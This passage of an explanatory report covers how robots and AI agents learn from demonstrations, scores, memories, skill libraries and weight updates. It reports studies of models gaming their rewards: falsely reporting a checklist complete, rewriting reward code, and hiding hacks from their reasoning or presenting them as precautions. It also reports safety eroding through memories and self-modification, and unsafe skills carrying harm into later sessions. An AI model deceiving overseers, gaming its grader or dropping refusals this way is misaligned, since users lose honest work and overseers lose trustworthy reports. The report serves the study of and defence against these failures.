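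The second demonstration eliminates all but one of these four rules, but other rules still fit both demonstrations, such as "all cups, as long as they are empty" and "all cups, on whichever shelf has more room". No number of demonstrations can exclude every alternative, so the teacher has to think about which differences will matter. If the robot will have to handle cups with coffee in them, one of her demonstrations should include such a cup.

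She can also use the table with four objects as a test by setting it out after the first demonstration and watching what the robot moves.

### Does the robot follow the demonstration?

A neural network may infer the wrong task even when the demonstration logically leaves only one possibility. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, tested a robot arm in scenes where several tasks were possible, so it had to infer the right one from the demonstration. Before each movement, their model predicts the gripper's path as a line across the camera image. In 20 failed attempts to put a tomato in a grey bowl, 40% of the lines led to the wrong object or container. In 20 failed attempts to poke a toy hippo, 45% led to the wrong toy. The remaining failures came from clumsy execution.

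Adding demonstrations did not clearly help. The model put the tomato in the bowl in 55% to 65% of attempts with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three. With ten attempts per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. The predicted lines may be more useful to an overseer than extra demonstrations, because a person or a program can detect a line heading for the wrong object before the arm reaches it.

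A robot can also succeed without using the demonstration, by recognising a familiar scene and doing what it usually does there. In *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend a simple first check, which is to change only the demonstration and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. *JEDI* (2026) reports a test of this kind in a simulated scene where the policy had a default goal. The researchers demonstrated a different goal and gave no instruction in words. One version of the policy reached the demonstrated goal in 34% of attempts, and an improved version in 75%.

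Another test used pairs of demonstrations that differed only in the order in which the robot should handle the objects. The first version matched the demonstrated order 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two orders, while the improved version matched it 84% of the time. If the order doesn't affect the final arrangement, a tester who looks only at the end result would miss this difference.

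### Behaviour that nobody demonstrated

A useful robot has to adapt what it has seen, because objects move and tools go missing. *The Imitator Game* (2026) distinguishes four levels of imitation. At the first and most literal level, the robot repeats the motion. At the second, it brings the objects to the same final positions. At the third, it performs the same task with a different object of the same kind, and at the fourth, it adapts the task to another kind of object. As the scene differs more from the demonstration, the robot can copy less of the detail and has to work out more of the behaviour itself.

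S1 departed from the demonstration in several of Skild AI's examples. One video showed a person watering a plant with a watering can. The robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup. In another, the person filled a glass with juice. The robot's glass was already nearly full, so it only topped it up. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot performed the same step with a controlled movement.

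GEN-1.5 can unzip a pouch and then take money out of it, given a separate demonstration of each task. It produces the movements between the two tasks on its own, including changes of grip and recoveries from mistakes that neither recording contains.

The versions of GEN-1.5 that were briefly fine-tuned departed further from their examples. Generalist AI trained one on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot also swept with a banana when given one, and when given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Another version, after a single gradient step on a block-and-bowl task, was given a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. It removed the paper, put the block in and sometimes laid the paper back on top. Some versions that had learned only to put one block in one bowl began to sort blocks by colour or category.

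Generalist AI found that this kind of improvisation increased as the number of gradient steps fell, presumably because a lightly trained model stays closer to its original range of behaviour. This complicates oversight, because the less a teacher shows the robot, the more of its behaviour comes from earlier training that the teacher cannot inspect.

All of these robots acted sensibly, and a robot without such flexibility would be of little use in a kitchen. But a person who approves a demonstration has approved only one series of movements in one scene. In the notation above, she has examined d, while the robot will act on π_θ(a | o, d) for every observation o it receives. The cup of water might be somebody's medicine, and the paper might be there to keep flies off the food. She would have no reason to consider either possibility while watching a video with a watering can and an open bowl.

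A robot that infers a goal from a demonstration must also decide which odd details are mistakes. A spilled egg is clearly a mistake, but the robot might also "correct" a valve that a technician deliberately left half open.

A robot can also make the reverse mistake and leave out a detail that the teacher meant as a requirement. Huang and colleagues give the example of an object that must be held by its handle. A robot that grips it elsewhere can still put it in the right place, so a photograph of the finished job would not show the mistake. An approval is therefore more reliable if the reviewer has watched the robot work in scenes that differ from the demonstration video in relevant ways. People can also correct the robot while it works.

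### Teaching a software agent by recording the screen

Office software now offers the same kind of teaching. OpenAI added it to its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to the blog post *Record and Replay* (2026). Anthropic released a similar feature for Claude in July, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026).

OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes how a user performs a task on a Mac while Codex observes the actions and the contents of the windows. Codex then drafts a skill file that describes when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. The user can refine this draft, and Codex works from it in a later session with new inputs. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* says that a recording for Claude can last up to about ten minutes, and that the user can read the proposed skill before choosing whether to save it.

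The user can read and correct the draft rule, as with other learning stored as text, but she has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong.

Both companies acknowledge that a recording leaves things out. OpenAI advises users to name the inputs that will vary and to add "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions and decision points. Anthropic suggests talking during the recording, because the screen doesn't show why someone skips a step. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example records herself reconciling a bank statement and skips one deposit because the customer is disputing it. The recording shows only that she skipped a line. The agent might conclude that it should skip that customer, deposits of that size, or the fourth line of every statement.

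Demonstrations help software agents. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, describes an agent that converts a recording into a list of subtasks, each with a test for when it is complete. At every step the agent sees the whole list but gets detailed instructions only for the current subtask. If the instructions conflict with the screen, the agent relies on the screen. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the share the agent fully completed from 17% to 35%. *Work2Skill* (2026) reports smaller gains from skills that an agent wrote after studying recordings of people. Average scores rose by about 5 to 11 points on one set of tasks and 3 to 8 on another, depending on the model.

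In both cases the agents repeated the tasks shown in the demonstrations, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a recorded skill carries over to a different task. *Work2Skill* also automatically checks each finished skill, but only for the structure of the file and whether the agent used the required tools, so a well-formed file with a wrong rule would pass.

### When a demonstration brings no gain

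General-purpose language models can now control robots directly, and demonstrations sometimes do not help them. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every target position for a pair of simulated arms, while ordinary software converted its choices into joint movements. Without any demonstration, the model outscored all 40 specialised robot policies on a public leaderboard.

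The researchers then gave it one demonstration from a different layout of the same task and compared the results over 340 matched pairs of task and layout. The success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it described the same movements in text. The first drop might be due to chance, but the second is too large to easily attribute to chance.

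Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations but could not confirm either. The model may already have understood the tasks and failed because it lacked precision, or it may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout. Their setup makes the first more plausible, since every prompt already described the task and its scoring stages, so the demonstration could add little about what to do.

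Demonstrations did help in other experiments that gave less information in the prompt or used the video better. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on real robots. With a video of a person doing the task, the model picked up a towel and a notebook in two of three attempts each. Without the video, it failed all six attempts. When unscrewing a bottle cap, it succeeded in none of three attempts without a demonstration, two of three with a robot's video, and all three when the video came with the recorded actions. Three attempts per condition are very few, but the model succeeded more often with a demonstration in all three tasks.

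Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, found that the agent's success depended a lot on how it saw the demonstration video. Their agent, also built on GPT-6 Astra, planned the work and called a separately trained policy for delicate grasps. On long tasks with the objects in new positions, it succeeded 72% of the time with its usual text notes, 66% when it also had the whole video in its context window, and 84% when it could instead look up a short clip of the step it was working on.

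Clips could not make up for missing physical skill. In failed episodes, the agent looked at 21 clips on average, compared with 4 in successful ones, and kept returning to the same kind of step without solving it. This limit had more serious consequences when Zhang and colleagues moved GPT-6 Astra from simulation to real robot arms. The model seemed to understand the tasks better than it could carry them out safely, and the researchers stopped the tests after its movements damaged equipment.

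## How a few trials or examples can teach the wrong behaviour

An agent that can learn a useful routine in four attempts can learn a dishonest one just as fast. The bookkeeping agent that posts leftover sums as "bank charges" is hypothetical, but researchers have observed language models finding similar shortcuts when their own scores were all they had to learn from. Some models also start giving harmful advice after reading a few bad examples, even on unrelated questions.

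### Reflecting on a low score

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly that reflecting on a low score can lead a model to cheat in ways it almost never tries otherwise. They tested four OpenAI models, all trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

In the main task, a user has started an expensive experiment and asks the model whether the preparation checklist is complete. The model was responsible for some items that it did not do, and it is now too late to do them. The user says she will check later whether the model lied. The model gets a reward of 1 for reporting that the checklist is complete and −1 for reporting the truth.

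After an honest answer, the model is shown its reward of −1 and prompted to reflect on how it could do better. It then tries again with all of this in its context window. The run ends when an attempt earns the required reward or the model runs out of attempts.

GPT-4o-mini cheated in 2% of 512 runs in which it could reflect on earlier scores, but never in 10,240 single attempts without an earlier score. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, models other than GPT-4o-mini cheated in up to 97% of runs. More capable models cheated more often and after fewer reflections.

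These rates are hard to apply elsewhere because the model could earn a high reward only by gaming the task. A score of −1 in effect marked the honest answer as wrong, whereas in most real tasks a model can also succeed honestly. Every run used the same task prompt, the two o1 models had only 32 runs each, and all four models are now old. The models that cheated also didn't always plan to deceive. In some transcripts, the model tried to complete the missing items, although it had been told in the prompt that it was too late to do so.

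Reflection alone never led a model to rewrite the code that calculates its reward, the most serious form of cheating in the study. In a second experiment, McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts from runs with reflection, then tested it on single attempts. In two of three repetitions, the trained model occasionally rewrote its reward code, which never happened when the training examples came from single attempts. The comparison is weak, because two of the three repetitions with single attempts produced too few examples to continue. Developers who train on transcripts should still take the result seriously, because training can teach the next model a shortcut that an earlier model found in its context window.

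### What 10,000 clean attempts can prove

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of cheating on any single attempt. The chance that it never cheats in 10,000 independent attempts is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

That is a strong result, but it applies only to a model that has not yet seen a score. If the same model cheats in 2% of runs with reflection, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is

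1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The extra opportunities to cheat in a run of several attempts explain only a small part of the difference. If each of ten independent attempts had a 0.03% chance of cheating, cheating would occur in at most 0.3% of runs, about a seventh of the measured rate. The rest must come from what the earlier attempts added to the context window.

Testers can find this kind of behaviour with fewer attempts by testing whole runs. If it appears in 2% of runs, they need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even with ten attempts per run, that is 1,490 attempts, compared with the 10,000 that revealed nothing.

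If testers see no cheating in 100 whole runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, or about 300 cases in 10,000 customer sessions. The result also applies only to the rewards they tested. A customer's grader may reward something no tester thought of, or may be wrong.

### Reward hacking in newer models

Some newer models still find shortcuts in this way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports an experiment in which models played a series of text games within one context window, and the researchers could verify whether a model had cheated. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games, including wins and losses, before they found the hack. Once a model had used the hack, it almost always did so again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setup.

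*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) calls hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the first hack leaves a working method in the context window, and a model that learns from its history would probably repeat it. Under either explanation, the best time for an overseer to intervene is at the first hack in a session.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents exploited shortcuts in tasks that required tools. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two studies used different versions of Claude Sonnet and different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet cheats only when it has a long history to learn from.

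A model can also go wrong by trusting bad feedback. In *COBALT*'s (2026) coding experiments, some of the tests that graded a model's programs were incorrect. The model could not edit the tests, so it had to either keep a correct program or change it to satisfy a wrong test. Even the latest models in the study often followed the wrong feedback. Training on examples with incorrect tests helped only partly. If the bank's statement contained an error, the bookkeeping agent would face the same choice, and it would get a perfect score for copying the error into the ledger.

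*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in small text worlds with two scores, one visible to the agent and a hidden one for safety. Leading models often did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one, without any training on these tasks. In a test of whether an agent lets people interrupt it, high safety scores were accidental, because they came from models that had misunderstood the environment.

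Further reinforcement learning did not fix the problem in the smaller models the researchers trained. These models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never found the safe one. Giving them a longer history or prompting them to explore did not help. Other researchers found the same early settling in bandit problems, but here it trained an unsafe behaviour into the weights.

Agents can also learn shortcuts from stored memories or from one another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how hacks spread between coding agents. In its experiments, agents sometimes left a hack in their code out of their reasoning, or presented it as a legitimate precaution, even though the model could recognise the same mechanism as a reward hack. An overseer who reads only the reasoning would miss such cases, and training that penalises a model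 for mentioning shortcuts can make them even harder to find.

### Bad examples in the context window

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first found it in models whose weights they had trained on harmful examples. In 2025, Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the context window could have the same effect. They attributed this to a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

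Their prompts showed the model a series of questions with harmful answers and left the last answer blank, so it was unclear whether the model had changed because it read harmful text or because the format led it to continue the pattern. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations separately. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. The advice appeared either as demonstrations of how an assistant answers or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 other questions, and a second model judged whether each answer was misaligned.

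With demonstrations, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained when the researchers removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. In one example, a person felt isolated after moving abroad. The model given demonstrations told them to cut off their existing social support, while the model given documents suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

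A further experiment used the same financial advice and varied what the model was asked to do with it.

| How the harmful advice appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue their style | 68.0% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with the same instruction | 52.3% |

When the documents contained safe advice instead, the instruction to continue produced no misaligned answers. Gemini therefore gave misaligned answers only when the documents contained a bad pattern and something led it to treat that pattern as its own.

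GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, and Grok 4.1 showed a smaller one, with a gap of 10.9 points for the financial advice. Grok's answers also depended on where the text came from. When told to continue the pattern, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared as its own earlier answers, but less than 2% if the same advice came from a tool, whereas Gemini followed the pattern in both cases.

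With the financial advice, Gemini's gap was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts, where the model refused more often. A developer who screens only for long sequences of harmful text would miss the short ones, which had the largest effect.

Liu and colleagues tested question answering rather than agents at work, but their result matters to developers who build harnesses. Many harnesses put past transcripts into the context window as examples for the agent to follow. If one of those transcripts contains a shortcut, the harness presents it in the format that affected Gemini most. The researchers advise developers to distinguish clearly between information for the model to use and behaviour for it to copy.

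### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Most shortcuts work on only one task. Posting leftover amounts as "bank charges", for example, doesn't help an agent write code. But a habit of working out what the grader will reward could help on almost any task, so it could spread during training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. Suppose training makes a model repeat its attempts in proportion to their rewards, and nothing else changes. If z is 1 for an attempt that shows a trait and 0 for one that does not, and r is the reward, then

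change in the trait's share = Cov(r, z) / average r.

Cov(r, z) is positive when attempts with the trait earn more on average than those without it. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.53. The trait's share then rises by (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3) / 0.53, or about 5 percentage points, in one round. After five rounds at the same rewards, the trait would appear in 54% of attempts.

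Training can reinforce a trait that does not cause higher reward, as long as the trait occurs in attempts that earn more. One study tracked features inside a model during training on school mathematics problems. Whether a feature was initially correlated with higher or lower reward was associated with the direction in which it changed, but not with how much it changed.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, given the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

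Suppose a developer has 1,000 batches of training. If all of them cover one task, all 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only on that task. If they are split equally among 100 tasks, only ten can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a habit that is rewarded on every task and transfers fully between them.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion but explicitly states the conditions for it. Reasoning about reward must give the trained model an advantage on average and carry over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not make reasoning about reward more effective, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but is not a form of reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour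 general skills of all kinds, most of which developers want.

The evidence on whether training makes models seek reward is mixed so far. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four test games without being told to, but a model can exploit a loophole without thinking about reward in general. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one training run of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

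Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that training will produce models motivated in this way. It suggests that telling a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, could help better motivations compete.

If the prediction is right, it matters most for agents that learn quickly after release. A model with this habit would need only a few scores from a customer's grader to work out what that grader rewards, however unfamiliar the task. No experiment on reward hacking in the context window has shown that the models found their shortcuts this way.

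### Correcting an agent as quickly as it learned

People can also correct a fast-learning agent quickly. If a few scores can teach it to use "bank charges", one sentence from the bookkeeper might be enough to stop it, without retraining.

The best direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. They gave Gemini messages that contained harmful advice and told it to continue in the same way. Some of the messages falsely claimed authority. Between 40% and 56% of Gemini's answers were misaligned, depending on the topic and the message. When the researchers added a system message (a higher-priority instruction) telling the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to 0 of 105 answers in all four combinations of topic and message.

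By the same arithmetic as before, a result of 0 in 105 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The system message was also present from the start, so the experiment shows that an instruction can prevent the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether an instruction can reverse a habit the agent has already formed. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence or keep trying over several turns.

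If an agent has learned a habit only in its context window, deleting the relevant text is a more certain remedy. People can also correct a bad rule more easily if they can read it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares learning through a rewritten system prompt with learning through reinforcement learning. A judge model looked for a stated hacking strategy in the rewritten prompt or, for reinforcement learning, in the model's reasoning. Hacking was easier to read when the model had learned through its prompt.

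Somebody still has to notice the problem, and nobody has a reason to look when the score is high. The correction may also be too narrow. An agent told not to use "bank charges" might post the difference to "office supplies" and get the same perfect score. The bookkeeper should therefore test the agent on another deposit that it cannot fully match before she relies on the correction.

It is also unclear whether reward-seeking would make a model harder to correct. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists this question first. The strongest reason for concern is that a model might please its overseers now to achieve something else later. Such a model would accept a correction while they were watching, whether or not it meant to follow it afterwards.

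## What agents keep: skill libraries, memories and weight updates

Whatever an agent learns in its context window disappears when the session ends unless the agent or its harness saves it. Agents now save programs they have written, notes on what worked, folders of instructions and, in some systems, changes to their own weights. How a lesson is stored determines whether an overseer can read it, which later tasks it will affect, and how to remove it.

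### Voyager's library of programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early agent with a skill library. It played the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make better and better tools. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with fixed weights, and it learned by adding programs to its library in a repeating cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's inventory, surroundings and past successes and failures.
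2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, and the harness runs it in the game.
3. The harness returns the game's messages and any programming errors to GPT-4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
4. If the task is complete, the harness stores the program with a short description.
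5. For the next task, the harness retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match the agent's plan, and GPT-4 can use them as parts of a new program.

To find matches, an embedding model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of the match between a query q and a description d is

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

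which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The program itself plays no part in this comparison. If two programs have the same description, the harness considers them equally relevant, even if one of them also deletes files.

Wang and colleagues then put the agent into a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It completed all 12 attempts. Without the library it still completed 11, but it needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds of prompting per task instead of 18 to 21, so in this test the library mainly saved time. AutoGPT, a different agent, completed none of the 12 attempts by itself but 4 with Voyager's library, so one agent can evidently use skills that another has learned.

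A program only had to achieve its task to enter the library. That is good enough in Minecraft, but a bookkeeping program that posts every leftover amount as "bank charges" would pass a similar test.

### The SKILL.md format

Most skill libraries for office and programming agents now hold written instructions as well as code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description. The agent loads it in stages:

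- At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt.
- When a task seems to match a description, the model opens that SKILL.md file and reads the full instructions.
- The instructions can refer to further files, which the model opens only if it needs them. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file.

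An agent can therefore have many skills installed without filling its context window. But the short description largely determines when the agent loads a skill. If the bookkeeping agent saves its routine under "reconciles deposits from card processors", it will probably load the routine for every processor, including one with a different fee structure.

A skill can also include scripts, which the model can run without reading them into the context window. This uses fewer tokens and makes the work more consistent, but someone who reads the transcript later may see that a script ran and what it returned without seeing what it did.

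Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. For example, developers can put any extra properties in its metadata field. One developer could use this field to record which session a skill came from, but another company's software might ignore it.

In 2025 Anthropic advised users to ask Claude to write its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill, and said it hoped to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

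### Memories distilled from past attempts

Many agents also keep shorter notes about earlier tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the usual design. After each task, the agent has a record of its actions, τ, and some feedback, r. It condenses these into a short memory E and adds that to a store M. When a new task x arrives, the harness selects a few relevant memories, M(x), and puts them into the prompt:

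y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

The output y now depends on past tasks, although the weights θ have not changed.

Both condensing and selecting can remove important information. Suppose a support agent refunds a customer whose kettle arrived broken, and the customer gives the agent five stars. The agent might condense this to "quick refunds earn top ratings", which leaves out the broken kettle. The harness may then select that memory whenever somebody mentions a refund.

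### Four components that can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, made the first systematic study of how self-improving agents go wrong without anyone intending it. They call this misevolution. They describe an agent by four components that it can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the arrangement of steps and model calls that the harness runs. If c stands for all four together, the update after task i is

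c_{i+1} = f(c_i, τ_i, r_i),

where f is whatever procedure the agent uses to improve itself. Designers choose f to make the total utility over all tasks as high as possible, and utility typically means performance. A change that raises performance and weakens a refusal therefore counts as an improvement.

Shao and colleagues tested each component separately. For memory, they had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down the strategies it learned. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without its strategies and 54.4% with them. The share it successfully completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced the requested code.

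A second memory experiment used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned high ratings, at the expense of the user or the business. None of the models did so without the history. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage such shortcuts, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often models take them in ordinary use.

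They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 but much less safe by round 60. Between those two tests, the logs recorded that it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This one new memory was apparently enough to change its behaviour, and a reviewer who inspected the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

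To test how safely agents make and use tools, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent could write a harmless tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second task was similar but carried a hidden risk, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In some of these cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in others the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. GPT-4o had the highest unsafe rate, at 76%, and the figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction reflects that model rather than the average.

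Another of their examples shows how reuse alone can cause harm. An agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later reused the tool on medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which can help someone identify a patient.

Agents were even worse at rejecting harmful tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked models to turn these into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused only one.

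The workflow experiment had the most innocent-looking change. An optimisation program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to solve programming problems, starting from a workflow that simply asks the model for an answer. It arrived at asking three times and picking one of the answers. With this workflow, the agent's refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that picked an answer tended to prefer more detailed ones, and a refusal has little detail. If each answer were an independent refusal with a probability of 36.3%, and the step always picked an answer that complied when there was one, the agent would refuse only when all three answers did:

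0.363³ ≈ 4.8%.

The result is close to what Shao and colleagues measured, even though real answers to the same request are not independent. The model had not become more willing to write malicious code.

Finally, Shao and colleagues studied models that train themselves. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. The team ran this method for 200 steps and measured the share of safe answers every ten steps. Although the problems had no explicitly harmful content, the share declined gradually, and no single step accounted for the decline. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

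Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

### Why harmless memories make an agent less careful

Shao and colleagues suspected that agents rely too heavily on past experience. To find out what in the memories causes the problem, Zhao and colleagues filled the memory of agents based on seven models with experience from harmless tasks only. Unsafe behaviour rose in all seven. On one set of harmful browser tasks, memories from past tasks raised the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out from 17% to 23%, and the share that GPT-4o carried out from 37% to 50%.

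Longer prompts can also make models less reliable. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17%, almost the same as at the start. The content of the memories must therefore have caused most of the increase.

Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done, but rarely when to stop. A note about lighting a stove is harmless, but it can help an agent carry out a request to start a fire. Unsafe behaviour also rose when the harness added more memories to the prompt, even though each memory was harmless on its own.

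Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the memories helped the agent format its commands correctly.

Storing refusals as well as successes reduced the harm, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests, so a developer can't solve the problem just by adding examples of caution to the store.

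### Results with newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated the memory and tool experiments with 11 newer models and tested whether a safety reminder in the prompt would help. The table shows the percentage of unsafe outcomes for five of these models in the customer service cases and in the test with malicious software projects.

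| Model | Service cases with memory | Same, with reminder | Malicious projects | Same, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 83.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 86.2 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 70 | 95.0 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 90 | 80 | 88.2 | 86.8 |

Without the added memories, none of these five models gave an unsafe answer in the service cases. The memories affected all of the 11 models except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields. But it accepted most of the malicious projects when it had no reminder, and it became less safe in Zhao and colleagues' browser tests. A model's resistance to one kind of bad lesson is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

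The reminder worked well against malicious projects for some models, presumably because they could detect the danger once the prompt drew attention to it. It worked less well against memories, and two models became less safe in the sales cases with the reminder. The rates for memory come from only about ten cases per field, so differences of 10 or 20 points between models mean little.

Self-modification did not always reduce safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues also let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some rewrote the file of basic instructions that guides their behaviour. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. All four resisted the attacks on more pages than before, though two improved by only one page. The researchers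 say the agents learned caution from the network's unusually large number of posts about security.

In the same experiment, the agents stored what they learned in many places, including new text files, logs, skill files, program code and their basic instructions. An overseer who checked only the official memory would have missed much of it.

### A bad skill can outlast the request that taught it

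*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill alone can carry harm from one session to another. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address each time somebody saves code. The user also asks the agent to make this the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone requests only the standard setup for a new copy of a project, and the agent includes the script.

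For harm to recur in this way, the agent has to write the unsafe step into a skill, load that skill for a later task, and follow it. Mao and colleagues recorded these three events separately. Every task started with a new conversation and a fresh computer environment, and only the skill library carried over. An agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and updated its library after every three. It then received three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers had checked that an agent without the library would do these tasks safely.

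The study tested 21 combinations of four agents and six ways of updating skills. One of the agents, Hermes, has skill updating built in. The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 it went on to do harm in a new session. These figures show what can happen under pressure, but they don't estimate the risk in an ordinary office, where far fewer than half of an agent's tasks are malicious. All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

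Learning from past tasks also improved the agents' work on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a manager who looked only at finished work would often have seen the agent improve.

### Learning written into the weights

Some systems change the model's weights during use. In test-time training, the harness briefly trains the model on the current task before the model answers. Other developers frequently fine-tune their models on user feedback, as Cursor does with Composer.

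To make such updates cheap, developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves an original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, called an adapter:

W′ = W + BA

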